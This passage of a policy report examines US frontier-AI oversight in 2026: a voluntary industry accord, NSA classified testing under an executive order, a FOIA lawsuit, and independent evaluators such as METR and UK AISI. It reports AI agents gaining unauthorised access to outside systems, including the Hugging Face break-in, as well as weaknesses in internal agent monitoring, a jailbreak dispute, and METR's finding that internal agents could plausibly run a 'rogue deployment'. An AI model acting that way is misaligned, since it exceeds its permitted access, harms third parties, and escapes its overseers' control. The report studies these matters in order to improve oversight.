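| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the work and receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027 |

The words "as intended" limit what the auditor does. Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model that broke into fourteen of twenty simulated networks, had signed the accord. The developer's auditor would check whether the company had run its network test properly and whether its monitoring worked. The accord would not require the auditor to say whether fourteen break-ins were too many or whether twenty networks were enough. Wheeler (2026) similarly objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their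 own oversight.

The auditor's findings go to the board committee. Görgen (2026) notes in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the accord gives no public authority the right to receive reports or impose sanctions. Independent directors may be willing to challenge managers, but they owe their duties to the company. The accord involves an outsider in only the first of the four steps from a test to a consequence, and the other three stay inside the company.

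NPR reports that the companies were already taking some of these measures or had promised to. The third layer could be a bigger change for Meta and xAI, which have worked less consistently with outside assessors.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball found that the parties had announced no way to enforce it, and Johnson described it as a statement of voluntary commitments. A company that broke its promise would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger. That anger could matter to companies that want government contracts or fear export controls, but it depends on what the president cares about at the time. It also doesn't give the public a standard to hold companies to.

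### What has happened since the signing

On the day of the accord, Trump suggested that about ten people would form a committee to "watch over the whole enterprise". The Straits Times reported that he was considering a ten-person board but did not say who might serve on it. The closest equivalent since then is the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, which organised the December meeting with the six companies.

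That meeting turned undated promises into a timetable, which voluntary agreements often lack. But the commitments were still voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Companies must also hire their auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards, so an auditor could begin with no settled standard to audit against. The White House calls these "internal standards" in a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, which suggests that each company will write its own.

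People who sell audits have criticised the lack of rules for auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, argues that a credible market protects careful firms from cheaper and less thorough competitors. Both writers' firms could gain from accreditation rules that favour established auditors. Their complaint is still reasonable, because the accord lets a company choose its own auditor, so it could look for a lenient one.

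### Self-regulation or a first stage of regulation

The accord leaves room for later legislation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps." Zuckerberg told reporters that the agreement was "a start" and would not be the only thing the companies ever did. The accord's design would also suit a statute. American law already requires public companies to have internal controls over their accounts, outside auditors and board audit committees. Congress could impose similar requirements for AI safety without inventing a new system, and by then the companies would have had some practice.

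In September the administration gave little sign of wanting this. Hours before the signing, Trump promised that the government would not support calls for "guardrails" on AI. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap, with the president opposed to federal legislation and Congress at an impasse. A voluntary agreement can also make a law less likely, because legislators who see companies hiring auditors may decide that the problem is under control.

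For now the accord is self-regulation that the government has endorsed and set dates for. Putting its four layers into law would make them compulsory, but they would become public oversight only if Congress also decided who sets the standard, who outside the company receives the auditor's report, and what happens to a company that fails.

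## The case for classified testing by security agencies

The September accord gives government testers no role, but at least two of its signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, had already shown unreleased models to federal officials that summer. Supporters of security-agency testing can argue that American government testing continues, and that security agencies took over the most sensitive work in the same month that officials told CAISSI to pause its public reports. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's classified systems, has the largest role.

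Government records support the claim that officials kept working on unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes 28 messages that officials sent to AI labs between June 25 and September 17, naming the organisations that could use a model before its release. Officials were therefore deciding who got early access, but the messages do not show how thoroughly anyone had tested the models.

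### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. It gave the Treasury, the Pentagon's NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to produce a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for working with developers.

A benchmark is a standard set of tests for comparing models. Officials use this one to set a threshold, and a model that crosses it can become a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that designation after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and other defense officials. The order does not define the "advanced cyber capabilities" that the benchmark measures. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

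Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help officials choose "trusted partners" for early access. These partners are meant to use the model to make critical infrastructure more secure. The government's 30 days come before the partners' access, so the public may have to wait longer.

The order gives the Commerce Department a small role. The three lead agencies must consult it, through the director of NIST, while they design the benchmark and the framework. But the NSA's director does not have to consult Commerce or NIST about a particular model, and the order does not mention CAISI under any of its names.

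Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, expects the process to operate as a classified intelligence function, with no public rulemaking to define it. It says the order sets no deadline for the government's answers and gives developers little room to challenge a designation. Ropes & Gray adds that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the threshold.

The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence, and it gives no official the power to block a release. Just Security, a legal publication, argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed a licence without a statute.

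Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model, takes part. The NSA runs its classified tests, and the director designates Heron as covered. Officials study the model for 30 days, and then the chosen partners use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems. The developer later releases Heron to everyone. The public sees only the system card and may never learn that Heron was covered. If officials wanted to stop the release, they would have to use a different law.

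The signed order closely resembles the one that Trump declined to sign in May. Lawfare reports that the White House called off that ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, while some industry officials wanted 14. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, identifies one other notable change. The signed order added the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the lead agencies consult, so even Commerce's small role came late. According to the University of Georgia's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, senior aides persuaded Trump that the administration could not put off a framework indefinitely.

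### Blocking a release without a licence

Ten days after the signing, the administration used export-control law to restrict access to AI models, a step the order did not authorise and the first such use of export controls by the government. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a Commerce Department letter that reached Anthropic on June 12. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30.

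Before the letter arrived, Anthropic had given the government a pre-release preview of the model and worked with officials to reduce the risks, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Later in June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and waited until July for approval to launch it broadly.

The left-leaning Center for American Progress called the programme de facto licensing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

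The episode both helps and hurts the case for security agencies. Under the accord, nobody outside a company can stop a dangerous release. Federal officials showed in June that they could do so in an evening. But they acted under a law written for exports, without a published standard for deciding when a model is too dangerous.

### The August framework

The administration finished its voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Semafor's sources said that these companies and Meta had still not seen the framework's details before a White House meeting on August 4, perhaps because the final text differed from the draft. Axios reported in September that officials presented the final text at the meeting but did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so attendees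 have had to rely largely on memory.

Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from anonymous people who attended or heard about that meeting. They told Axios that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that it leaves the last two terms unclear. One source paraphrased the definition as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". The order is more specific, since it bases the designation on a hacking threshold.

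During the 30-day review, the developer must limit its own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and log everyone who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review. They reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. A nearly finished model gives testers a better idea of what the public will receive, but a review that late cannot prevent incidents during training.

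The framework exempts open (downloadable) models, as three people familiar with the policy confirmed to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett for *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026). Officials told companies that the framework might expand to cover these models, according to the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026).

The exemption has practical reasons. The best open models are less capable than the best closed ones, and many come from Chinese developers who have no reason to volunteer. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the consultant Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). But nobody can recall an open model from the computers that already hold it, whereas a developer can withdraw a closed one after release, as Anthropic did in June. A test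 before release would therefore matter more for an American open model with dangerous abilities than for a closed one.

The order neither required officials to publish the framework nor classified it. In August a White House official told Axios that the administration would not share a document with everybody merely because it was unclassified. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) lists those left guessing, including researchers, policymakers, American allies and companies outside the process. A coalition of groups from the left and right asked for the text, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objected that the public would not learn the reasoning behind any evaluation. The text was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which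 models it covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

### The freedom of information case

The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, tried to get the framework through the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records but lets agencies refuse on specified grounds. On August 7 it asked two White House offices, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau for the framework's text, the names of participating companies and the legal basis. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse set up under the June order in which the government and companies coordinate finding and fixing software flaws.

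Protect Democracy sued on September 1. Its reasons include the administration's record of retaliating against AI companies, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). The group argued in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) that the order classifies only the benchmarking method and that officials had already shown the framework to private companies.

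The government had produced 132 pages by mid-September, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The two sides also reached an agreement that month, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories of records in a joint report to the court on September 15. On October 30, the government refused to release the key documents despite the agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total.

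| Withheld records | Length | Grounds the government gave |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 pages | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; privileged internal advice |
| A draft executive order, dated May 24, with discussion of legal authority | 7 pages | Privileged internal advice |
| 28 messages to AI labs naming trusted partners | 46 pages | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

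The national security exemption applies to properly classified records. The government's letter claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". That claim is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August implying the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or the official may have spoken imprecisely. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds by November 6.

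### What secrecy protects

Suppose the NSA discovers that Heron can break into a common type of hospital network by combining several known flaws. Publishing this immediately would tell criminals which model to use and which networks to attack. The agency could instead tell the hospitals and their software makers first, so that they can repair the flaws before most attackers know about them. The GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse and early access for trusted partners both serve this purpose.

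The NSA can also design tests that a company cannot. Through its spying, it learns which weaknesses foreign governments exploit and how their hackers work. A test based on that knowledge would better measure the danger a model poses, but publishing it could reveal to those governments what the NSA had learned about them. Secrecy also keeps the test useful, because a developer could train a model on the exact tasks if it knew them, or aim to finish just below the score that counts as dangerous if it knew that score.

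Companies may share more information when they trust officials to keep it confidential. The government says it derived the lists of trusted partners from confidential customer lists, which a developer would not want its rivals to see. Companies that report software flaws also worry about lawsuits and disclosure, and the 2015 law gives them some protection. A senior official quoted in Protect Democracy's brief said that without this law GOLD EAGLE would be "fundamentally challenged". Congress let the law lapse for six weeks in 2025 and has since extended it only for short periods.

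This assumes that the agencies have enough skilled people. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that the Trump administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. The NSA is in a better position to do the testing, but nobody outside the government can check the quality of its work.

### Tasks, pass marks and verdicts

The arguments for secrecy are strongest for the test tasks and unrepaired flaws, and weaker for the pass mark. Officials could describe the pass mark in general terms without giving a score that developers could aim at. OpenAI already describes the "Critical" level in its safety framework this way.

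Governments seldom need to keep their verdict on a particular model secret for long. UK AISI published GPT-6.2 Astra's results on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, without giving instructions for an attack. Criminals could already read OpenAI's announcement that a model had reached the company's highest level for hacking. A government that confirmed or disputed such an announcement would show customers whether they could believe the company, while telling attackers little. If publishing a verdict would point to an unrepaired flaw, officials could wait until it was fixed.

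When officials act on evidence they do not publish, the public cannot check their claims, as the dispute over Fable 5 shows. Rozenshtein recounts that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, claimed a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic described a narrow jailbreak that revealed a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. A competent tester could check these claims, but the government published no test results, so Congress and Anthropic's customers had to decide which side to trust.

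The government has even less reason to keep the framework itself secret. It sets rules on confidentiality, access and partners, and the companies most affected have seen it. If a few lines reveal the threshold, officials could black them out and publish the rest, although the government says no part of the text can be released separately.

Whether to publish the names of trusted partners is a harder question. A published list could reveal a developer's customers, and perhaps show attackers which organisations have a powerful unreleased model. But early access is valuable, and secret lists make favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of an administration that lets the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. Officials could reduce that risk by publishing the criteria for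 choosing partners and giving the names to a congressional committee.

### Biological weapons and model conduct

The order's benchmark covers only hacking. If a model were average at hacking but could give dangerous help to someone making a biological weapon, the NSA's director would have no basis under the order for designating it as covered. The framework's reported wording, "national security risks", might be broad enough to include biology, but the term is undefined, so developers cannot tell whether they must prepare for a biological test.

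General-purpose models may well improve at many things at once, in which case a hacking threshold would also catch most of those with dangerous biological knowledge. Officials could then test them for other dangers during the 30 days, but the order doesn't require this. The NSA also has no obvious advantage in biology. CAISI's remit does include biological and chemical weapons, so the order leaves this work to an agency with a small budget, no permanent director and no formal role in designating models.

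A model's conduct gets even less attention. A hacking benchmark does not test whether a model will attack something without being told to. When OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the public needed to know why, and whether it might happen again. According to the September Axios report, the framework had no process for companies to report such incidents publicly. Officials may learn about them privately, but the organisations whose systems are at risk would have to wait for the developer to tell them.

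### Whether legislators can oversee it

Congress regularly oversees secret work. Its intelligence committees receive classified briefings about the NSA, and their members could question officials about the benchmark without making it public. For the test tasks, this oversight is a reasonable substitute for publication.

It works less well for the rest of the programme. Few members sit on those committees, and they cannot repeat what they hear when the full House or Senate debates an AI bill. Several senators wrote to the administration in August asking for critical information about the framework, which suggests they had not received it through private channels. Legislators also need to know the framework's legal basis before they decide whether to change it, and the only record the government identified on that subject was the draft order it withheld.

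State legislators are in a weaker position because they have no intelligence committees to brief them on the NSA. Protect Democracy told the court that California's legislature was about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal rules. Josh Becker, a California state senator, filed a declaration supporting the case. A state that cannot see what federal officials test may duplicate their work or leave a gap that it assumes they have covered.

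### Tester, customer and opponent

The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which buys AI models and has spent much of 2026 in conflict with Anthropic, a leading developer. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of military work. So the official who decides whether Anthropic's next model is a covered frontier model works for a department that Anthropic is fighting in court.

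In August a federal judge in California found that the designation was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and did not rest on a credible threat, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. But on September 25 a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation 2–1. HSF Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk.

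The two designations rest on different laws, so the rulings conflict less than they seem to. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026), and the September ruling still stood in mid-November. A final win for the government would establish only that the designation was lawful. The Pentagon would still have reasons to judge Anthropic's models more harshly than those of a supplier that accepts its terms.

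The June export controls had already raised this suspicion. Rozenshtein notes reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking ability, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded to the controls by celebrating the Pentagon's earlier break with Anthropic. The controls may still have been justified, because a danger can be real even when officials also hold a political grudge. Commerce, not the NSA, also sent the letter.

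Being a customer can also bias a tester in the supplier's favour. The Pentagon has a contract with OpenAI for AI on classified systems, so it would suffer some of the harm if officials delayed one of OpenAI's models. The NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so it might want to use a model that is unusually good at hacking. This doesn't prove that NSA staff would misreport a score, and there is no public evidence that they have.

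Such conflicts of interest are common in government, and agencies usually manage them by having someone else check their work. An outside panel with security clearances could repeat a sample of the NSA's tests and report whether the agency had treated developers alike. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, proposed something similar in June, days before the export-control letter. He wanted the government to be able to block a dangerous model on the basis of a third-party assessment, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The June order doesn't provide for such an assessment or give developers any rights they could enforce in court.

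## The case for independent testers who publish their findings

Companies can leave bad test results out of a system card, and security agencies can classify them. Either way, the public has to trust the company or the agency about how dangerous a model is. Supporters of independent testing want people who neither build the models nor work in secret to test them and publish what they find.

Supporters of independent testing disagree about who should do it. Some want a civilian government institute like UK AISI. Others want private firms and nonprofits like METR, with much deeper access to AI companies than they usually get now.

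### What both groups accept

Both groups start from the fact that developers have a stake in the results of their own tests. Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given how the practice has worked in other industries. This distrust also hurts honest companies, because a reader of Heron's system card cannot tell whether a careful or a careless company wrote it. A careful company therefore gets little credit until an independent tester confirms its results.

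Someone with the right skills has to examine companies' private evidence and tell the public what it shows. If companies published all of it, some would help attackers or rivals, and most readers could not interpret the rest. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives much the same reason for letting outside evaluators in. The company wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but will not publish information that is commercially sensitive or useful to criminals.

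Both groups also disagree with the defenders of classified testing. They argue that a tester can publish its results while leaving out the details of an attack, as UK AISI did with Zero Energy.

### A government institute or private assessors?

A government institute has a stronger claim to speak for the public than a private assessor such as METR, which nobody elected. UK AISI answers to ministers, who answer to Parliament, and describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. But a government can also silence its own institute, as American officials reportedly did when they told CAISI to pause its reports. It would find it harder to silence several private assessors, although a developer could still refuse to work with the ones it disliked.

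An institute can also draw on other parts of the government. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design of Zero Energy. Brundage and colleagues do not want the public to depend entirely on governments for technical expertise, staff and speed. UK AISI's record is good evidence that a government body can have the expertise, since it studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years. Private assessors often specialise. Apollo Research tests for deception, and SecureBio works on biological dangers.

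There are so few leading AI developers at present that either a single institute or a market of private assessors could cover them, though the market could in principle grow faster. Anthropic now hosts a METR team of six. Placing a team that size at each of the five or so frontier labs would take about 30 people and cost about $10.5 million a year, at IFP's estimate of $350,000 per technical employee. That is slightly more than Congress gives CAISI for all its work, but a government that wanted its own staff inside every lab could afford it.

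Taxpayers pay for an institute, while donors or developers pay for private assessors. Money from a developer can give an assessor a reason to please that developer, which METR avoids by taking no payment from Anthropic. But donations may not be enough to fund dozens of such teams.

The two groups' plans are compatible. Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that oversees the auditors of public companies. The nonprofit could strip bad auditors of accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. A public institute could keep running the tests that need secret knowledge, while private teams did the long examinations of companies' internal practices.

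### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues set out the most detailed plan for private assessors. Several of the group work for organisations that assess or insure AI, including METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company, and these organisations could gain from a bigger market for audits.

Besides checking a company's claims about safety and security, their auditors would measure its practices against its own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry. The audits would cover four kinds of risk:

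- deliberate misuse of a model, for instance to hack a company
- unintended behaviour by the model
- theft of the model or of users' data
- wider social effects, such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm

An audit would examine the whole company, including its computers, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. An audit limited to public products would have missed the weaknesses that let OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face during internal testing.

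The auditors would need to do far more than question the model. Depending on the audit, they might study the model's internal workings and training records, examine how the company divides its computing power, review its governance records, and interview staff. To protect secrets, the company could show the most sensitive material to only a few of the auditors, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could summarize any material too sensitive even for that.

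Auditors would choose their own measures instead of only checking the company's. The company could correct factual errors in a draft but not influence the conclusions. Because a company can change its model within days of an audit, auditors would state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse once those conditions no longer applied. Auditors would repeat their in-depth examinations periodically, return after a major release or serious incident, and monitor some systems continuously.

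Brundage and colleagues grade audits using four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. Each level describes how much confidence an audit can give, which depends on how much the auditor had to take on trust.

| Level | Feasibility in January 2026 | What a reader may conclude from a favourable audit |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best current practice, and the recommended minimum for frontier AI | The company's claims about a particular system hold up, if the information it gave the auditor was accurate |
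| AAL-2 | A near-term goal for the leading companies | The company's wider practices also match its claims, and less depends on its word |
| AAL-3 | Not yet feasible | The conclusions rest on fewer assumptions still, but serious deception remains possible |
| AAL-4 | Not yet feasible | The company has not deceived the auditor about anything important |

An AAL-1 auditor of Heron could confirm that the model broke into fourteen of twenty networks, but might not discover that the company had run the test on twenty other networks, got a worse result and withheld it. An AAL-2 auditor would see more of the company's records and have a better chance of finding the unreported test. Only an AAL-4 auditor could assure the public that no such test existed.

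An excellent audit could establish with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor, so a high level doesn't mean that a model is safe. An announcement that a company has "passed an audit" is hard to interpret without knowing the audit's level. The September accord requires each company to hire an outside auditor or evaluator but sets no level, so a shallow audit could satisfy it.

The proposal would also give the full report only to boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators. Everyone else might get a summary or a redacted version, so the public would depend heavily on the auditor's honesty. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient firm, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs.

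### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded assessments put part of this plan into practice. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, compare them to the on-site inspections common in nuclear power, banking and meat production. Ordinary outside tests miss much of what happens when a developer uses a model in its own research. An evaluator on site can see the company's live systems, ask staff about anything odd and follow up unexpected findings.

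METR has done most of the work of this kind so far. The first two assessments below are the ones Charnock and colleagues count as embedded.

| Dates in 2026 | Company | Evaluators | Time | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Anthropic | One METR employee | Three weeks | Part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents |
| July and August | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research | Six days on site | The behaviour of the agents that broke into Hugging Face |
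| August 12 to October 29 | Anthropic | METR staff equal to about 2.5 full-time workers | Eleven weeks | How much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research |
| From October | Anthropic | Six METR employees | Ongoing | Risk assessments |

In March a single METR employee found several previously unknown weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic's own staff had more time and better access, so the result is good evidence that an outside reviewer helps. METR published an account of the exercise on March 26. The exercise was a small pilot that covered only part of Anthropic's monitoring, so it provides little evidence about the monitoring at other companies.

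METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* then combined the findings with METR's own tests and with information and models that developers had shared. METR examined whether AI agents working inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity.

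The OpenAI investigation had a narrower purpose and worse conditions. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, wanted to understand how the agents behaved during the Hugging Face incident. They could not question the model involved or inspect the relevant infrastructure data directly. They also had more records than a few people could read in six days, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. METR published its findings in August.

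Charnock and colleagues recommend going well beyond these early efforts. Evaluators would stay permanently and have the same access as employees who do similar work, and the company would have to explain any refusal. They would examine at least the monitoring and security controls for the company's internal agents, and whether its models stay aligned throughout development.

The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information but not findings that were merely embarrassing, and the evaluators would tell readers if a redaction affected their conclusions. Serious or unresolved problems would go to the board or another oversight body and, if that failed, to the government.

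Evaluators who work on site will see trade secrets, some by accident, and may uncover misconduct that exposes the company to lawsuits, so companies have reasons to hesitate. Supervision, vetting and restrictions on what evaluators take home can reduce the risk to trade secrets. Uncovering misconduct is partly the purpose of independent testing, though clear rules on publication would at least let companies know what to expect.

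The public also faces a danger, because evaluators who spend months among a company's staff may come to see its problems as the staff do, or may hope for a job there. Rotating evaluators and drawing them from more than one organisation would help, but few people now have the necessary skills.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun doing so with METR and was working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. According to the journalist Akinai Kanehiro (2026), the METR team has office space and company hardware, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis. Illinois will require large developers to commission annual independent audits, but evaluators currently get this kind of access only when a company invites them.

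### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Outsiders have also changed what the public knows by checking a company's reasoning. Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed several of them. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and thought the report mostly represented its evidence clearly.

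In May, METR was more critical of Anthropic's February report on the risks of automating AI research. AI systems that could do this research alone might improve themselves faster than people could check them. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR (2026) found problems with the survey's sample size, questions and framing, and said it provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

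The dispute continued over Anthropic's next report. In the public version, from August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and although the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, it considered a figure above two plausible. METR, which had read the private version, calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

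The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models in mid-July was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. People who had read only the public version would have thought Anthropic was further from its threshold than its private estimate suggested, although the public statement was not false and METR didn't accuse the company of hiding a danger.

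During its eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR separately estimated how fast the company was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025. The figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. These are rough estimates, but Anthropic's rivals, regulators and customers previously had only the company's own account.

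METR's requests also led Anthropic to an incident that it had missed. In July, the company searched about 141,000 test records and reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. While gathering records for METR in August, it noticed a set that the search had left out. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth case, from January, that the company found in those records. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. Anthropic found the fourth incident itself, but it might not have done so without having to prepare for an outside review.

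### UK AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

UK AISI has added a different kind of evidence by running its own tests instead of checking a company's. Until 2026, its cyber ranges contained a vulnerable path for models to find. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small and weakly defended company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts.

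Zero Energy was meant to be much harder. UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps. It has stronger security controls and follows many of the practices experts recommend to real companies. According to Constantin, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen before in its ranges.

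| Model | Runs in which it solved Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that his staff had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

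UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) shows that both models can break into a fairly secure network without human help. But the conditions favoured the models. The safeguards were disabled and there were no human defenders, whereas a real company's security team might notice an intruder during an attack that usually takes 15 hours or more. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than UK AISI had intended, so the results do not show how often they would have succeeded from the planned starting point.

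UK AISI judged that the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. OpenAI defines a model as "Critical" if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

Zero Energy mainly tests the second ability, and on only one simulated network. Irregular came closer to testing the first when it had GPT-6 Astra work on real software and hardware. The model solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the most difficult category. Irregular's results alone would leave more doubt about the rating than UK AISI's do, but they do not contradict the rating, because a model needs only one of the two abilities to qualify for it.

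The confirmation is useful because a developer rating its own model might understate a danger to avoid delay, or overstate the model's power to impress customers. UK AISI's results make both less likely here. But the institute did not test whether OpenAI's safeguards were strong enough to justify releasing a model with these abilities, which matters more to most people than the rating.

The public also learned the results late, on December 1, about two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra launched. UK AISI had tested it from November 10 to 13, before the release, so OpenAI may have known the results when it rated the model.

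### Short access, early versions and tests that are too easy

METR's staff had ten business days to use Claude Mythos 5.1 for the work described in METR's September 2026 summary. They ran only a few tests of their own. Most of their evidence came from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview an employee. METR could judge whether this evidence was consistent, but it could not have checked most of it in that time.

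Testers may also see a different version of the model than the public gets. METR assessed an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and recorded its observations on September 23, more than six weeks before it published them. A developer can improve a model's abilities or change its behaviour in that time.

Some tests become too easy for new models almost as soon as testers finish building them. In its June 2026 summary, METR reports that Claude Mythos 5 did so well on 38 of its hardest software tasks that METR could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgement on trends and other evidence. Zero Energy has the same problem. Once a model solves a range every time, testers can use that range to judge how much more dangerous the next model is only by measuring its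 speed and cost.

Deeper access helps with these problems but does not remove them. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models even during its eleven weeks at the company.

### Who controls the published text

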